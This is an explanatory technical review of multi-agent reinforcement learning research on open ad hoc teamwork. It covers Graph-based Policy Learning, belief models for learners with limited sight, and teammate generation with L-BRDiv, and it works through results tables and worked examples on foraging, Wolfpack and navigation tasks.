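The joint-training benchmarks used fixed teams. A learner in an open team may start with one teammate and meet two others twenty steps later, without having trained with any of them. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* introduced Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL) for this problem and compared it with six alternatives. Rahman and colleagues later described the same experiments in more detail and extended the method to learners with limited sight. In the experiments below, the learner sees the whole grid and everything its teammates do, but not their types.

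### How teammates come and go

The foraging task uses an 8×8 grid with three foods. Agents and foods have random levels from 1 to 3, and an episode ends when the food is gone or after 50 steps. A teammate stays for 15 to 25 steps and then leaves. After waiting for 10 to 20 steps, it joins a randomly ordered queue and re-enters with a newly drawn type when the team has room. Wolfpack follows the same procedure, but its stays are longer than those in foraging, where the food does not move and a team might otherwise finish before anyone had left.

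The foraging teammates come from nine types. Eight are scripted agents from earlier experiments: Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's four foragers, and the two leaders and two followers that Albrecht and Stone used. Each scripted agent sees a square three, five or seven cells wide. The ninth type learned to forage by reinforcement learning in a group of four and sees the whole grid.

A team has at most three agents during training and at most five during testing, including the learner, but the types of teammate stay the same. The test therefore measures whether a learner can handle larger teams and new mixtures of teammates, but not new types of teammate.

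Every agent that helps load a food receives the food's full level, much as in the 2013 version. A learner therefore earns as much for joining a teammate who could load the food alone as for helping one who could not. It earns nothing from food that others load without it. Its return measures how much food it helped to load, not how much the team collected, and would average 6 if it helped with every food.

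### Graph-based Policy Learning

At each step, GPL chooses the learner's action as follows:

1. Infer types. A recurrent network reads each agent's position, its level in foraging, and the whereabouts of the food or prey. From these it updates a list of numbers for each agent, called a type vector. A newcomer's vector starts at zero, and GPL deletes the vector of an agent that leaves.
2. Predict actions. A graph network, of the kind that Tacchetti and colleagues used to predict trained agents' moves, turns the type vectors into a probability for each action of each teammate.
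3. Value joint actions. Two further networks estimate the learner's return for any combination of the agents' actions.
4. Average. GPL weights these values by the predicted probabilities and compares the learner's own actions.

The learner never receives a teammate's true type, even in training. It learns the type vectors only by learning to predict actions and returns.

If *s* is the state and *a* lists every agent's action, the value in step 3 is

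Q(s, a) = Σ_j Q_j(a_j) + Σ_(j,k) Q_jk(a_j, a_k)

The first sum runs over all agents and the second over all pairs of agents. Each term also depends on the type vectors. VDN, the value decomposition method from the joint-training benchmark, has only the first sum. The pairwise terms let GPL represent a reward that two agents earn only by acting together. They cannot exactly represent a reward that requires three agents, such as the reward for collecting a level-3 food surrounded by three level-1 agents.

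Let *i* be the learner and q(a_j) the predicted probability that teammate *j* takes action a_j. GPL treats the teammates' choices as independent of one another at each step, so the value of the learner's own action is

Q̄(s, a_i) = Q_i(a_i) + Σ_j Σ_(a_j) q(a_j) [Q_j(a_j) + Q_ij(a_i, a_j)] + Σ_(j,k) Σ_(a_j, a_k) q(a_j) q(a_k) Q_jk(a_j, a_k)

Here *j* and *k* refer only to teammates. The formula greatly reduces computation. Five foragers with six actions each have 6^5 = 7,776 joint actions, but GPL needs only 30 individual values and 360 pairwise ones. The same two networks compute the values for every agent and pair, so a larger team needs no new networks.

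### One decision with one teammate

Suppose the learner, Ann, and a teammate, Bob, stand beside a level-3 food that neither can load alone. Each can load or leave, and Ann could leave to collect a smaller food by herself. The networks give these values:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Ann loads | 0.5 |
| Ann leaves | 1.0 |
| Bob loads | 0.2 |
| Bob leaves | 0 |
| Both load | 2.5 |
| Any other pair of actions | 0 |

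The value of joint loading is 0.5 + 0.2 + 2.5 = 3.2. If GPL predicts that Bob will load with probability 0.7, Ann's options are worth

- load: 0.5 + 0.7 × (0.2 + 2.5) + 0.3 × 0 = 2.39;
- leave: 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.14.

Ann should load. If Bob's behaviour so far suggests a probability of only 0.1, loading is worth 0.77 and leaving 1.02, so she should leave. The two options are equal at a probability of 0.2. Bob's individual term doesn't affect Ann's choice at this step because it adds the same amount to both options, and the same is true of the terms for pairs of teammates in larger teams.

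Those terms do matter for learning. After each step, GPL compares its value for the joint action that actually occurred with a target,

y = r + γ max Q̄(s′, a_i)

where *r* is the reward and s′ the next state. Suppose Ann loads, Bob unexpectedly leaves, and the target is 1. GPL compares this with its value for that combination, 0.5, and raises the estimate. Ordinary Q-learning has only one value for loading. If that value is 2.39, it lowers it, although Ann chose well and earned nothing because Bob left. Such errors can average out over many games, but they make learning noisier.

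The experiments include two versions of GPL. GPL-Q takes the action with the highest value except when exploring. GPL-SPI chooses actions randomly, favoring those with higher values, and its learning target uses the average action value weighted by the same probabilities.

### Returns in larger teams

The four other single-learner methods leave out parts of GPL. Plain Q-learning (QL) passes the type vectors directly to an ordinary network that estimates the value of the learner's actions. GNN uses a graph network instead. QL-AM and GNN-AM also predict teammates' actions, but feed the predicted probabilities into the value network as extra inputs. MADDPG and DGN train a whole team jointly.

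Each method trained for 6.4 million steps with eight random seeds. The researchers saved the policies every 160,000 steps and tested those from the point where the average return in training teams was highest. They therefore did not use the larger teams to choose which policies to report. The table gives mean test returns with 95% confidence intervals:

| Method | Graph network | Predicts actions | Values joint actions | Foraging | Wolfpack |
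|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPL-SPI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.40 ± 0.16 | 37.61 ± 1.69 |
| GPL-Q | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.32 ± 0.22 | 36.36 ± 1.71 |
| GNN-AM | Yes | Yes | No | 1.80 ± 0.11 | 30.87 ± 0.95 |
| GNN | Yes | No | No | 2.07 ± 0.13 | 8.88 ± 1.57 |
| QL-AM | No | Yes | No | 1.22 ± 0.29 | 14.24 ± 2.65 |
| QL | No | No | No | 1.41 ± 0.14 | 20.57 ± 1.95 |
| MADDPG | Jointly trained | – | – | 0.91 ± 0.10 | 19.20 ± 2.22 |
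| DGN | Jointly trained | – | – | 0.64 ± 0.9 | 2.18 ± 0.66 |

The interval for DGN on foraging is probably a misprint for 0.09. In Wolfpack, a two-hunter capture earns the learner a reward of 4, so GPL-Q's return equals about nine such captures in 200 steps, and plain Q-learning's about five. The best response to these teams isn't known for either task, so it is unclear how much higher the returns could be.

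### Which component matters

Rahman and colleagues point out that in Level-Based Foraging, all the methods except the two jointly trained ones had similar returns during training. Their returns diverged only when the team grew. In the larger teams, the graph network without action predictions scored 2.07, compared with 1.41 for plain Q-learning.

Part of this gap probably comes from how the methods receive their input. QL and QL-AM need an input of fixed length, so the researchers gave them four teammate slots and filled the empty ones with −1. Each arriving teammate took a random slot, so every slot was filled at some point in training. But training teams never had more than two teammates, while in testing all four slots could be full. A graph network avoids this problem because it processes however many agents are present. Its advantage on foraging is evidence that it generalises better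 across team sizes, but not that it cooperates better with any particular type of teammate.

In Wolfpack, the graph network scored less than half as much as plain Q-learning when neither predicted teammates' actions. Adding these predictions as inputs raised the graph network's return from 8.88 to 30.87 but lowered plain Q-learning's from 20.57 to 14.24. From the returns during training, Rahman and colleagues conclude that such predictions help only if the method also values joint actions. The Wolfpack test returns contradict this as a general rule, since GNN-AM, the graph network with predictions, improved greatly without valuing joint actions.

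The comparison with GNN-AM comes closest to testing GPL's central idea, because GNN-AM also has a graph network and action predictions. GPL-Q scored 29% higher than GNN-AM on foraging and 18% higher on Wolfpack. The experiment changed three things at once, so the gain could come from the pairwise values, from averaging over predicted actions, or from learning about the whole joint action.

GPL's lead over the simpler GNN on foraging is less certain. Rahman and colleagues call it significant, but the table in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, which reports the same returns, marks only GPL-SPI's foraging score as significantly different from those of the other single-learner methods. In a further experiment with learners trained in teams of two, GPL-Q again did best on Wolfpack, but on foraging it did not differ significantly from GNN or GNN-AM.

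An analysis of GPL's values in Wolfpack helps explain its success there. During training, GPL learned to give a teammate's individual term a higher value the closer that teammate was to the prey the learner was hunting. It also increasingly favoured pairs of actions that completed a capture over other pairs. Both make sense for hunting, but the analysis does not show how much they added to the return.

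None of the comparisons tests type inference by itself. Even plain Q-learning, which was plain only in how it valued actions, received type vectors from a recurrent network, so it could also use a teammate's past behaviour.

### Were the jointly trained agents at a disadvantage?

To test joint training, Rahman and colleagues first trained whole teams with MADDPG, which assumes a fixed team, or DGN, a graph-based method that allows for changing membership. They then took one agent from each trained team and placed it among the scripted and learned teammates. They attribute these agents' low returns to the unfamiliar partners.

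The researchers also tested these agents with their own training partners, in changing teams of up to five. The results support this explanation for DGN but not for MADDPG:

| Method and task | With its own partners | With the ad hoc teammates |
|---|---|---|
| DGN, foraging | 1.65 | 0.64 |
| DGN, Wolfpack | 9.36 | 2.18 |
| MADDPG, foraging | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| MADDPG, Wolfpack | −1.15 | 19.20 |

DGN lost 61% of its return on foraging and 77% on Wolfpack when its partners were unfamiliar. MADDPG did better with unfamiliar partners than with its own. In larger Wolfpack teams, its return was negative because its penalties for standing alone beside prey exceeded its rewards from captures, so it had hardly learned to hunt. With ad hoc teammates, it could benefit from hunters that already knew how to reach the prey.

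Changing membership may have contributed to these failures. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) describes a firefighting task in which deep Q-networks and MAPPO received significantly less reward when agents could join or leave. An action's value is hard to estimate if the agent leaves before the action produces a reward.

The design of the 2021 comparison also put joint training at a disadvantage. The single learners had practised with all nine teammate types in the test, while the jointly trained agents had met none of them. The jointly trained agents also had no memory, so they could not use past behaviour to tell teammates of different types apart. The researchers had left memory out because they saw no need for type inference in joint training. They also chose the network sizes and training settings for plain Q-learning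 and reused them for the other methods. This could have hurt GPL too, but it adds to the doubts about MADDPG, which was also among the weakest methods in Papoudakis and colleagues' foraging benchmark.

The comparison is a fair test of what happens when these particular agents leave their teams and join an ad hoc one, but not a fair ranking of joint training against ad hoc methods. A fair ranking would require a stronger joint training method with memory, and teammates at test time that neither method had trained with.

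### Later work on open teams

*Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* reuses the foraging and Wolfpack tasks to compare GPL-Q with CIAO, which keeps GPL's structure but requires the pairwise terms to be zero or more. One of CIAO's two versions has a term for every pair of agents, as GPL does, and the other has terms only for pairs that include the learner.

The researchers trained with up to three agents, as before, but tested with up to nine, using five seeds. The version with every pair beat GPL in most tests with up to five or nine agents. The version with only the learner's pairs tended to do better in smaller teams. With up to three agents, CIAO and GPL performed about equally on foraging, which again suggests that small foraging teams are a poor test of the difference between these methods. The researchers report returns only in graphs and used foraging episodes of 200 steps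 instead of 50, so the returns can't be compared with those in the table above.

*Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the foraging task so that agents can create new teammates in exchange for a penalty. In the best plan, a level-2 agent creates one copy of itself, making a team of three that is strong enough to load a level-5 food. PPO, MAPPO and VDN all learned this plan. Joint training can therefore handle a growing team when the agents decide when it grows and every newcomer is part of the same training, but neither condition holds for an ad hoc learner.

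*Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (2026) tests its drone-pursuit method in teams whose membership changes and in fixed teams of three pursuers, with unfamiliar teammates and surroundings in both cases. The difference between the two results indicates how much the changes in membership matter. The GPL comparison lacked this control. Membership changed in both training and testing, so the returns cannot separate the difficulty of a changing team from that of working with several types of teammate at once.

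The broader benchmark in *JaxAHT* does not include GPL, and its foraging returns are on a different scale, with a maximum of 0.5. Each method had a controlled computing budget and separately tuned settings, unlike in the GPL experiments. No method was consistently best, and modelling teammates helped mainly in tasks where teammates had distinct roles. This is consistent with the GPL experiments, where action predictions helped one learner on Wolfpack and hurt another.

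## Inferring what unseen teammates are doing

In the Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL) experiments, the learner could see every teammate at every step. Rahman and colleagues then restricted its view to test whether it could still infer what its teammates were doing. They used Level-Based Foraging, Wolfpack and Penalised Cooperative Navigation, with at most three agents in training and five in testing, as before.

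| Task | Grid | What the learner sees | Largest share of the grid in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 12×12 | The 5×5 square around itself | 17% |
| Wolfpack | 10×10 | Hunters and prey within a Manhattan distance of 3 | 25% |
| Navigation | 12×12 | The 5×5 square around itself | 17% |

Manhattan distance is the number of horizontal steps plus the number of vertical steps. The limits apply only to the learner. A teammate's type, which is hidden from the learner, includes what the teammate can see. Similarly, a robot from one factory may have no information about the sensors on a robot from another.

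Researchers had studied ad hoc teamwork with limited sight before, but in teams with fixed membership. *Online Ad Hoc Teamwork Under Partial Observability* (Gu et al.) presented ODITS, which learns a compact description of how teammates behave and then trains the learner to approximate that description from its own observations.

### Four things the learner may not know

A learner with a restricted view may have to infer whether each teammate is still on the team, where it is, what type it is, and what it will do next. The first three largely determine the teammate's next action.

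Take a foraging example in which Ann, the learner, has level 1 and stands beside a level-3 food. Bob, who has level 2, has just walked out of her view. Ann remembers a level-1 food some distance away, and the episode is so close to its end that she has time to collect only one of the two. A food pays each loader its full level, so leaving earns her 1, while staying earns her 3 if Bob comes back to help and nothing if he doesn't. She should stay if the probability that he comes back in time is above 1/3. Three judgements go into that probability:

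- Is Bob still on the team? A foraging teammate stays for 15 to 25 steps, with every length equally likely. Bob had been there for 17 steps when Ann last saw him, and he needs three more to return and load. Of the nine lengths that are still possible (17 to 25), six are long enough, so the probability is 2/3.
- What type is he? From his earlier moves, Ann gives a probability of 0.7 that he goes to the nearest food, and 0.3 that he goes only to food he can load alone.
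- Where is he? Ann gives a probability of 0.8 that her food is the one nearest to him.

The product is 2/3 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.37, so staying is worth about 1.12 and Ann should wait. If Bob had already been there for 20 steps when she last saw him, only three of the six remaining lengths would be long enough, so staying would be worth 0.84 and she should leave.

In Wolfpack, suppose the learner is two moves from a prey and sees no other hunter. Several steps ago, it saw a teammate heading towards a second prey on the other side of the grid. If that teammate is a type that waits until another hunter is near before closing in, the learner may do well to join it. If the teammate moves at random or has left the team, the learner should stay near the prey it can see.

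Both examples concern plans. At the moment of success, agents in both tasks can see everything that matters. An agent beside a food can see every other cell beside that food, because none is more than two rows or two columns away. So can a hunter beside a prey, because the other three cells beside the prey are exactly two moves away. A learner can therefore do fairly well by approaching food or prey and reacting to whoever appears.

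Navigation does not allow this, because the other destination is usually out of view. At the last step of an episode, the learner should enter its own destination only if the probability that a teammate is covering the other one is above 1/6. Suppose it knows that three teammates are present but not where they are. If each is equally likely to be in any of the 119 cells outside the learner's view, the probability that one is on the other destination is 3/119, or 2.5%, and entering would lose 0.17 on average. The learner therefore needs to know roughly where its teammates are, because a correct count alone is almost useless.

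### Updating a belief exactly

The learner's belief covers who exists (*e*), the state of the grid (*s*), the teammates' types (θ) and the actions they have just taken (*a*). After each new observation *o*, Bayes' rule gives

new belief ∝ p(o | e, s) × p(e, s, θ | previous situation, a) × p(a | previous situation) × previous belief

The symbol ∝ means the learner rescales the results so they add up to 1. A guess about the team becomes more probable if it fits what the learner now sees, could easily have arisen from the previous situation, and requires only actions that such teammates would likely take.

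A learner can carry out a calculation like this exactly if it starts with enough knowledge. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2022), in *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks*, gave their agent a list of possible tasks, each with a complete model of the world and of how teammates behave in it. For every task on the list, the agent keeps a probability b(x) for each state *x*. After taking action *a* and observing *z*, it updates the probability of each state *y*:

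b′(y) ∝ O(z | y, a) × Σ_x P(y | x, a) b(x)

*O* is the probability of the observation, and *P* is the probability of moving from one state to another. Because *P* includes the teammates' usual behaviour, the agent does not need to see their actions. Tasks under which the observation was likely gain probability over the others. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method, ATPO, on two partially observable versions of the pursuit domain and on the cooking game Overcooked.

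The sum over *x* limits how well this approach scales. Five agents can occupy a 12×12 grid in about 58 billion ways, before counting food, destinations or types. Rahman and colleagues also wanted a learner that starts without models of its teammates, so they trained neural networks to approximate the belief.

### Three approximate beliefs

All three methods keep GPL's way of choosing actions and change only the information that goes into it.

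**AE-GPL** uses an autoencoder. Its encoder network condenses the learner's observations and past actions into one list of numbers for each teammate. The encoder is recurrent, so the lists can reflect something the learner saw many steps ago. A decoder network is trained to reconstruct the current observation from the lists and to predict the actions of the teammates in view. If it succeeds, the lists must contain useful information about those teammates. The learner acts on these lists, which include no separate measure of uncertainty. If an unseen teammate may have gone either left or right, the same numbers have to represent both possibilities.

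**Variational autoencoder (VAE-GPL).** Here the encoder produces the mean and spread of a normal distribution over such lists. GPL draws several samples z_1, z_2, … from that distribution, calculates the value of each action for every sample, and takes a weighted average:

value of action = Σ_k q(z_k) × value given z_k / Σ_k q(z_k)

In this formula, q(z_k) is the probability density of the sample. A wide distribution lets the learner consider several situations at once. However, probable samples are already drawn more often, so the formula counts their likelihood twice. With many samples, this is equivalent to halving the variance, so the learner acts as if it were more certain than its belief implies.

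**Particle filter (PF-GPL).** A particle is one complete guess about who exists, where everyone is, what types they are and what they just did. The method keeps one, five or ten particles and gives each a weight. At every step it does the following:

1. Draw a new set of particles from the old one, favouring those with high weights.
2. For each particle, guess what the teammates just did.
3. Guess who is now present and where.
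4. Update the types.
5. Calculate a new weight.

The networks that make the guesses in steps 2 and 3 have access to the new observation, so they favour guesses that fit it. To avoid counting that evidence twice, the filter divides by the probability with which these networks proposed the guess:

weight = probability of the observation × (predicted / proposed probability of the actions) × (predicted / proposed probability of the state)

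The predicted probabilities come from separate networks that do not use the new observation.

Suppose a navigation episode is at its last step and the learner is beside one destination. In both of the learner's particles, Dee was one cell west of the other destination, just outside the learner's view. In one particle she now steps east onto that destination, and in the other she steps west into view. The learner sees only empty cells. For simplicity, assume the predicted and proposed probabilities of the state are equal, so the last factor is 1.

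| | Dee stepped east | Dee stepped west |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of the action | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Proposed probability of the action | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability of seeing only empty cells | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Weight | 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.5625 | 0.05 × 0.3 / 0.1 = 0.15 |
| Share of total weight | 0.79 | 0.21 |

Weighting the two outcomes by these shares, entering is worth 0.79 × 1 + 0.21 × (−0.2) ≈ 0.75, so the learner should enter.

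With so few particles, the filter easily drops less likely possibilities. If the episode continued, step 1 would draw new particles with probabilities 0.79 and 0.21. The less likely guess would disappear from a set of five particles 31% of the time, and from a set of ten 9% of the time. With only one particle, the learner treats its guess as certain.

### The full state is available during training

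When it acts, the learner has only its own observations and past actions. During training, however, the methods also use the full state of the environment and the actions of visible teammates. Training minimises the sum of four errors:

total error = belief error + state error + action error + value error

The belief error measures how well the belief accounts for the learner's own observations. The state error measures how well another network can recover the true state from the belief, including the parts the learner could not see. The other two errors come from GPL and concern predictions of teammates' actions and the learner's return.

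The full state thus gives the encoder an unseen teammate's true position, but the error in predicted actions is measured only for visible teammates. The learner has to predict unseen teammates' actions from what it has learned about the actions of visible ones. To estimate the value of a past step, it uses visible teammates' true actions and averages over the predicted actions of the others.

Many joint training methods also use the full state in a simulator, but a robot learning on the job would need cameras or other sensors covering the whole site. *Making Friends in the Dark* (2023), a later paper on ATPO, criticises ad hoc methods that depend on seeing the full state and teammates' actions, which it considers unattainable in real-world settings. The criticism applies to these belief methods only during training. ATPO avoids the problem by using models of the possible tasks and teammates,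 but someone has to supply those models too.

The learner's inputs also make part of the inference easier. Each possible teammate has an identity number and a marker for whether it is visible, and an unseen teammate's features are set to zero. When a teammate comes back into view, the learner therefore knows which one it is without having to work this out from movement alone.

### Returns in larger teams

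The main comparison is with GPL-Q, which treats the restricted view as if it were the whole state. It has no decoder and never trains on the hidden state, but its type network is recurrent, so it can remember. An earlier draft by Rahman and colleagues gives these returns for teams of up to five, averaged over eight training runs:

| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL-Q | 1.03 ± 1.70 | 23.39 ± 11.39 | 0.22 ± 1.26 |
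| Autoencoder | 0.95 ± 1.40 | 25.61 ± 8.45 | 1.02 ± 1.47 |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.13 ± 1.80 | 28.28 ± 22.72 | 0.71 ± 1.41 |
| Particle filter, 10 particles | 0.82 ± 1.42 | 19.66 ± 16.31 | 0.05 ± 0.27 |
| Particle filter, 5 particles | 0.76 ± 0.93 | 19.55 ± 20.36 | 0.06 ± 0.38 |
| Particle filter, 1 particle | 0.61 ± 1.16 | 14.73 ± 9.92 | 0.05 ± 0.35 |

In the published version, the navigation returns with larger teams are 0.96 for the autoencoder and 0.10 for GPL-Q, so both versions show the same large gap. Since covering both destinations earns 1, the autoencoder's return equals about one penalty-free success per episode.

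The draft describes the figures after the ± signs as 95% confidence bounds, but some are implausibly wide for that. GPL-Q's interval in foraging runs from −0.67 to 2.73, even though foraging has no negative rewards. The figures may instead show how much returns varied between episodes. Either way, the differences among GPL-Q and the two autoencoder methods in foraging and Wolfpack are much too small to rank them. The navigation result is clearer because the two autoencoder methods also earned far more than the others during training.

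The Wolfpack results also give a rough estimate of how much limited sight lowers scores, because the grid did not change. GPL-Q scored 36.36 with a full view and 23.39 with the restricted view, a drop of about 36%. The variational autoencoder scored 28.28 with the restricted view, which would recover over a third of that loss if its difference from GPL-Q is real. The same comparison is not possible in Foraging because the grid grew from 8×8 to 12×12.

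GPL-Q probably did nearly as well as the belief methods in foraging and Wolfpack partly because the learner can see every teammate that matters when it loads food or captures prey. Rahman and colleagues also point out that GPL, which was built to handle changing teams, can treat a teammate who walks out of view as one who has left the team. This works as long as an unseen teammate has little effect on what the learner should do. In navigation, however, it ignores the most important fact, that an unseen teammate may be standing on the other destination.

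The autoencoder did best in navigation with only a single vector to represent what it can't see, while the particle filter, which has the most explicit belief, earned almost no reward. GPL-Q's failure there therefore does not show that an agent needs an explicit probability distribution over what it can't see. GPL-Q and the autoencoder both have recurrent memory, but a major difference is that only the autoencoder was trained to reconstruct its observations and the hidden state. This extra information in training may explain much of the gap, but the comparison does not separate its effect from that of the autoencoder's design.

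### How accurate were the beliefs?

Rahman and colleagues also measured the beliefs directly. For each task, they recorded one episode played by the method with the highest training return. They then ran every method's inference networks on that episode, using versions saved at different points in training, and scored three kinds of prediction:

- teammates' actions, by the probability the method gave to what they really did, including those out of view;
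- the hidden state, by the probability the method gave to the true one;
- teammates' existence, by the squared error.

Of the three, action prediction was the best guide to a method's return, which makes sense because GPL's choices depend directly on these predictions. The particle filters were clearly the worst at predicting actions, while GPL-Q and the two autoencoder methods were better on all three tasks.

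State prediction mattered most in Cooperative Navigation. To avoid the penalty there, a learner has to judge whether a teammate is near a destination the learner cannot see, which depends on the teammate's position. The autoencoder predicted states significantly better than the other methods in this environment, although GPL-Q and the variational autoencoder predicted actions about as well as it did.

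The particle filters had the lowest error in predicting teammates' existence but earned low returns. The navigation example with three teammates shows how this can happen. A learner that knows exactly how many teammates there are, but not where they are, should stay out of its destination. It then earns zero, close to the particle filters' return of about 0.05.

The existence score may also be less demanding than it seems. The paper's text describes it as the error summed over individual teammates, but the figure caption describes it as the error in their total number. If the caption is right, a method could score perfectly without knowing which teammates are present. For example, if Ann and Bob are present and Cal is not, a method that guesses Ann and Cal gets the total right but is wrong about both Bob and Cal.

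Rahman and colleagues suspect that the particle filter did badly because it mostly lacks recurrent networks. Types pass through a recurrent network, but guesses about positions, existence and actions depend on what the previous particle contained. If a particle failed to record that Dee set off for the far destination, no later step can recover that information. In foraging, the return rose from 0.61 with one particle to 0.82 with ten. In Wolfpack, almost all of the gain came between one and five particles, and in navigation adding particles didn't help. Ten particles is still very few for guesses about several agents on a grid of 144 cells, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a much larger filter could do.

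The prediction scores come from a single episode per task. The confidence intervals were calculated by repeating the inference on that episode, so they capture randomness in the method but not differences between episodes. An episode with other teammates or more distant destinations could change the ranking of the methods. The episode may also favour the method whose policy generated it. In navigation, that method was the autoencoder, so its lead in state prediction was measured on situations its own policy tends to produce.

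None of the three scores measures type inference separately. The lists of numbers that represent types can't be checked against correct values, and a good action prediction could come from recognising a teammate's type or from knowing what most teammates do in that position.

### When the teammates change too

The published version adds two single-agent methods that do not model individual teammates. PPO, the algorithm each agent uses in IPPO, has a reactive network here. DVRL (deep variational reinforcement learning) keeps ten particles but treats the teammates as part of the environment. In training, both achieved returns comparable with those of the belief methods, even though PPO had no memory.

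The researchers then tested the methods with unfamiliar teammates. They trained eight agents with PPO, each from a different random seed, and added them to the existing pool. Unlike the learner, these agents could see the whole grid.

The single-agent methods no longer did as well as the others. In foraging, PPO's return was 0.03, compared with 0.80 for the best method. PPO may have learned movements that worked with the familiar teammates, such as following them to food. Because it had no memory, it could not detect over several steps that the new teammates behaved differently.

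But poor cooperation alone does not explain PPO's return of 0.03. If agents and foods have random levels from 1 to 3, as in the earlier foraging experiment, a learner can load a randomly chosen food alone two thirds of the time, and any food gives a reward of at least 1. PPO's learner therefore collected hardly any of the food it could have loaded by itself. Teammates that could see the whole grid may have reached much of the food first, but the best method had the same teammates and still achieved a return of 0.80.

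PPO also lacked other features of the belief methods. Like plain Q-learning in the earlier comparison, it had a fixed number of teammate slots and no graph network, and it did not predict teammates' actions. Any of these differences could have contributed to its failure, so the result is stronger evidence for combining GPL with a belief model than for the belief model alone.

The belief methods also transferred poorly in some settings. In navigation, the autoencoder's return fell from 0.96 with larger teams of familiar types to 0.24 with unfamiliar teammates. Knowing where a teammate was a few steps ago helps only if the learner can predict where it went next. If a new teammate takes a different route or goes to the other destination first, the learner's estimate of its position gets worse with every step the teammate is out of view.

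Even this test mixed old and new teammates. The original foraging pool had nine types, so if the researchers drew evenly from the enlarged pool, slightly fewer than half of the teammates were new. The new teammates were also all trained with the same algorithm and may have resembled one another. Returns could be lower still with only new teammates or with a more varied set.

Once a teammate entered, it also kept the same policy until it left. *Collaboration with Dynamic Open Ad Hoc Team via Team State Modelling* (Sun, Zhang and Cao, 2025) dropped this assumption. Its method, Open-OTAF, clusters teammates' behaviour without fixing the number of clusters in advance. It uses the Chinese restaurant process, in which a new case is more likely to join a large cluster but always has some chance of starting its own. For example, if two clusters have six and three members and the weight for a new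 cluster is 1, the starting probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The learner can therefore treat an unfamiliar way of playing as a new type instead of assigning it to the nearest known one. Sun and colleagues report higher returns and faster learning than earlier methods on foraging, Wolfpack, navigation and FortAttack, a game in which a team defends a fort.

A learner could also reduce its uncertainty by going to look. In the foraging example, Ann might step towards the place where Bob disappeared and find out within a move or two whether he was coming back. Rahman and colleagues suggest designing learners that choose actions partly to improve their beliefs, or that communicate with teammates. Their own belief methods don't directly reward finding things out, so a learner will go and look only if it learns in training that this raises its return.

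## Testing with teammates never met in training

The test in the belief study included both familiar and unfamiliar types of agents, and the unfamiliar ones all came from one training algorithm. Experiments on Level-Based Foraging show how much the result of such a test depends on which unfamiliar teammates the researchers choose and how they convert returns into a score.

### A best response for every possible teammate

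*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) argues that to work well with anyone, a learner must be able to use every policy in the minimum coverage set. This is the smallest group of policies that contains a best response to every possible teammate.

One test environment is a grid on which two agents that can't see each other earn a reward by arriving at the same corner at the same time. The set of best-response policies has four members, one for each corner. A teammate that goes to one corner 55% of the time and to each of the others 15% of the time doesn't require a fifth policy, because the best response is always to go to the corner that teammate chooses most often.

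A learner that can carry out every policy in the set, and can tell which one its teammate calls for, needs nothing else. The researchers therefore try to generate one training teammate for each policy. Two earlier methods, BRDiv and LIPO, reward pairs of agents for doing well together and badly with members of other pairs. This can go wrong when mixed pairs also earn something. Suppose the corners A, B, C and D pay as follows:

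| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

LIPO adds up the returns of the four matched pairs and subtracts α times the returns of the mixed pairs. A group with one pair for each corner scores 36 − 48α. A group with two pairs that go to A and two that go to B scores 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α. LIPO therefore favours the second group, which never visits C or D, and a learner trained with that group never practises going there.

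The new method, L-BRDiv, instead requires each agent to score higher by a set margin with its own partner than with any other agent's partner. Two identical pairs break this rule because their members do equally well when they swap partners. Having one pair for each corner satisfies it because matched pairs earn at least 8 and mixed pairs at most 6. During training, L-BRDiv gives more weight to the requirements the agents still fail.

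The foraging task has two agents and three items. Both agents must load together to collect an item, and each item pays 0.33. The researchers count six policies in the minimum coverage set, one for each order in which a team can collect the items. They tested the learners with eight scripted teammates, labelled H1 to H8 but unrelated to Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's H1 to H4:

- H1 always goes to the nearest remaining item.
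- H2 always goes to the furthest remaining item.
- H3 to H8 each follow one of the six orders.

L-BRDiv found five of the six orders in three of its four training runs and four in the other run. BRDiv and LIPO found fewer, and learners trained with the teammates these two methods generated earned significantly lower returns in the test. Rahman and colleagues report the returns only in a graph. They acknowledge that some value of α might let the older methods find all six orders in foraging, but testing each value requires a full run of teammate generation.

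Six of the eight test teammates follow orders that the method was designed to discover, so a learner whose training covered five orders had already practised with close equivalents of most of them. The result is good evidence that finding more orders helps with teammates who follow fixed orders, but much weaker evidence that it helps with teammates who change their plans halfway through an episode.

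### Telling two orders apart

Until item A is gone, a teammate that collects the items in the order A-B-C behaves exactly like one that follows A-C-B. If B is then three columns east and two rows north of the teammate, and C is three columns east and two rows south, a step east brings it closer to both. The order becomes clear only when the teammate first steps north or south. A nearby learner can also walk east until then, so it loses no time by waiting.

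A learner can usually tell a teammate that follows the order A-B-C from one that follows B-A-C within the first few moves. But even a complete sequence may not identify the teammate. If A happens to be nearest, then B, then C, a teammate that follows A-B-C and one that always goes to the nearest item behave identically, so the learner would need to see another layout to tell them apart.

In the L-BRDiv experiments, the researchers removed information about the partner from each agent's observations so that no teammate could learn to recognise an unfamiliar partner and sabotage it. The learner therefore could not observe its teammate and had to infer the order from its rewards alone, using a memory that lasted over several episodes.

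Suppose the teammate waits at its next item until the learner joins it, and all six orders of the items are equally likely. The learner goes to an item and tries to load it. If loading still fails after the teammate has had enough time to arrive, the learner tries another item. It makes zero, one or two wrong visits before finding the teammate's first item, each with probability 1/3, and zero or one before finding the second, each with probability 1/2. On average it makes 1.5 wrong visits in the first episode, and never more than three. If it remembers the order, it can avoid wrong visits in the next episode.

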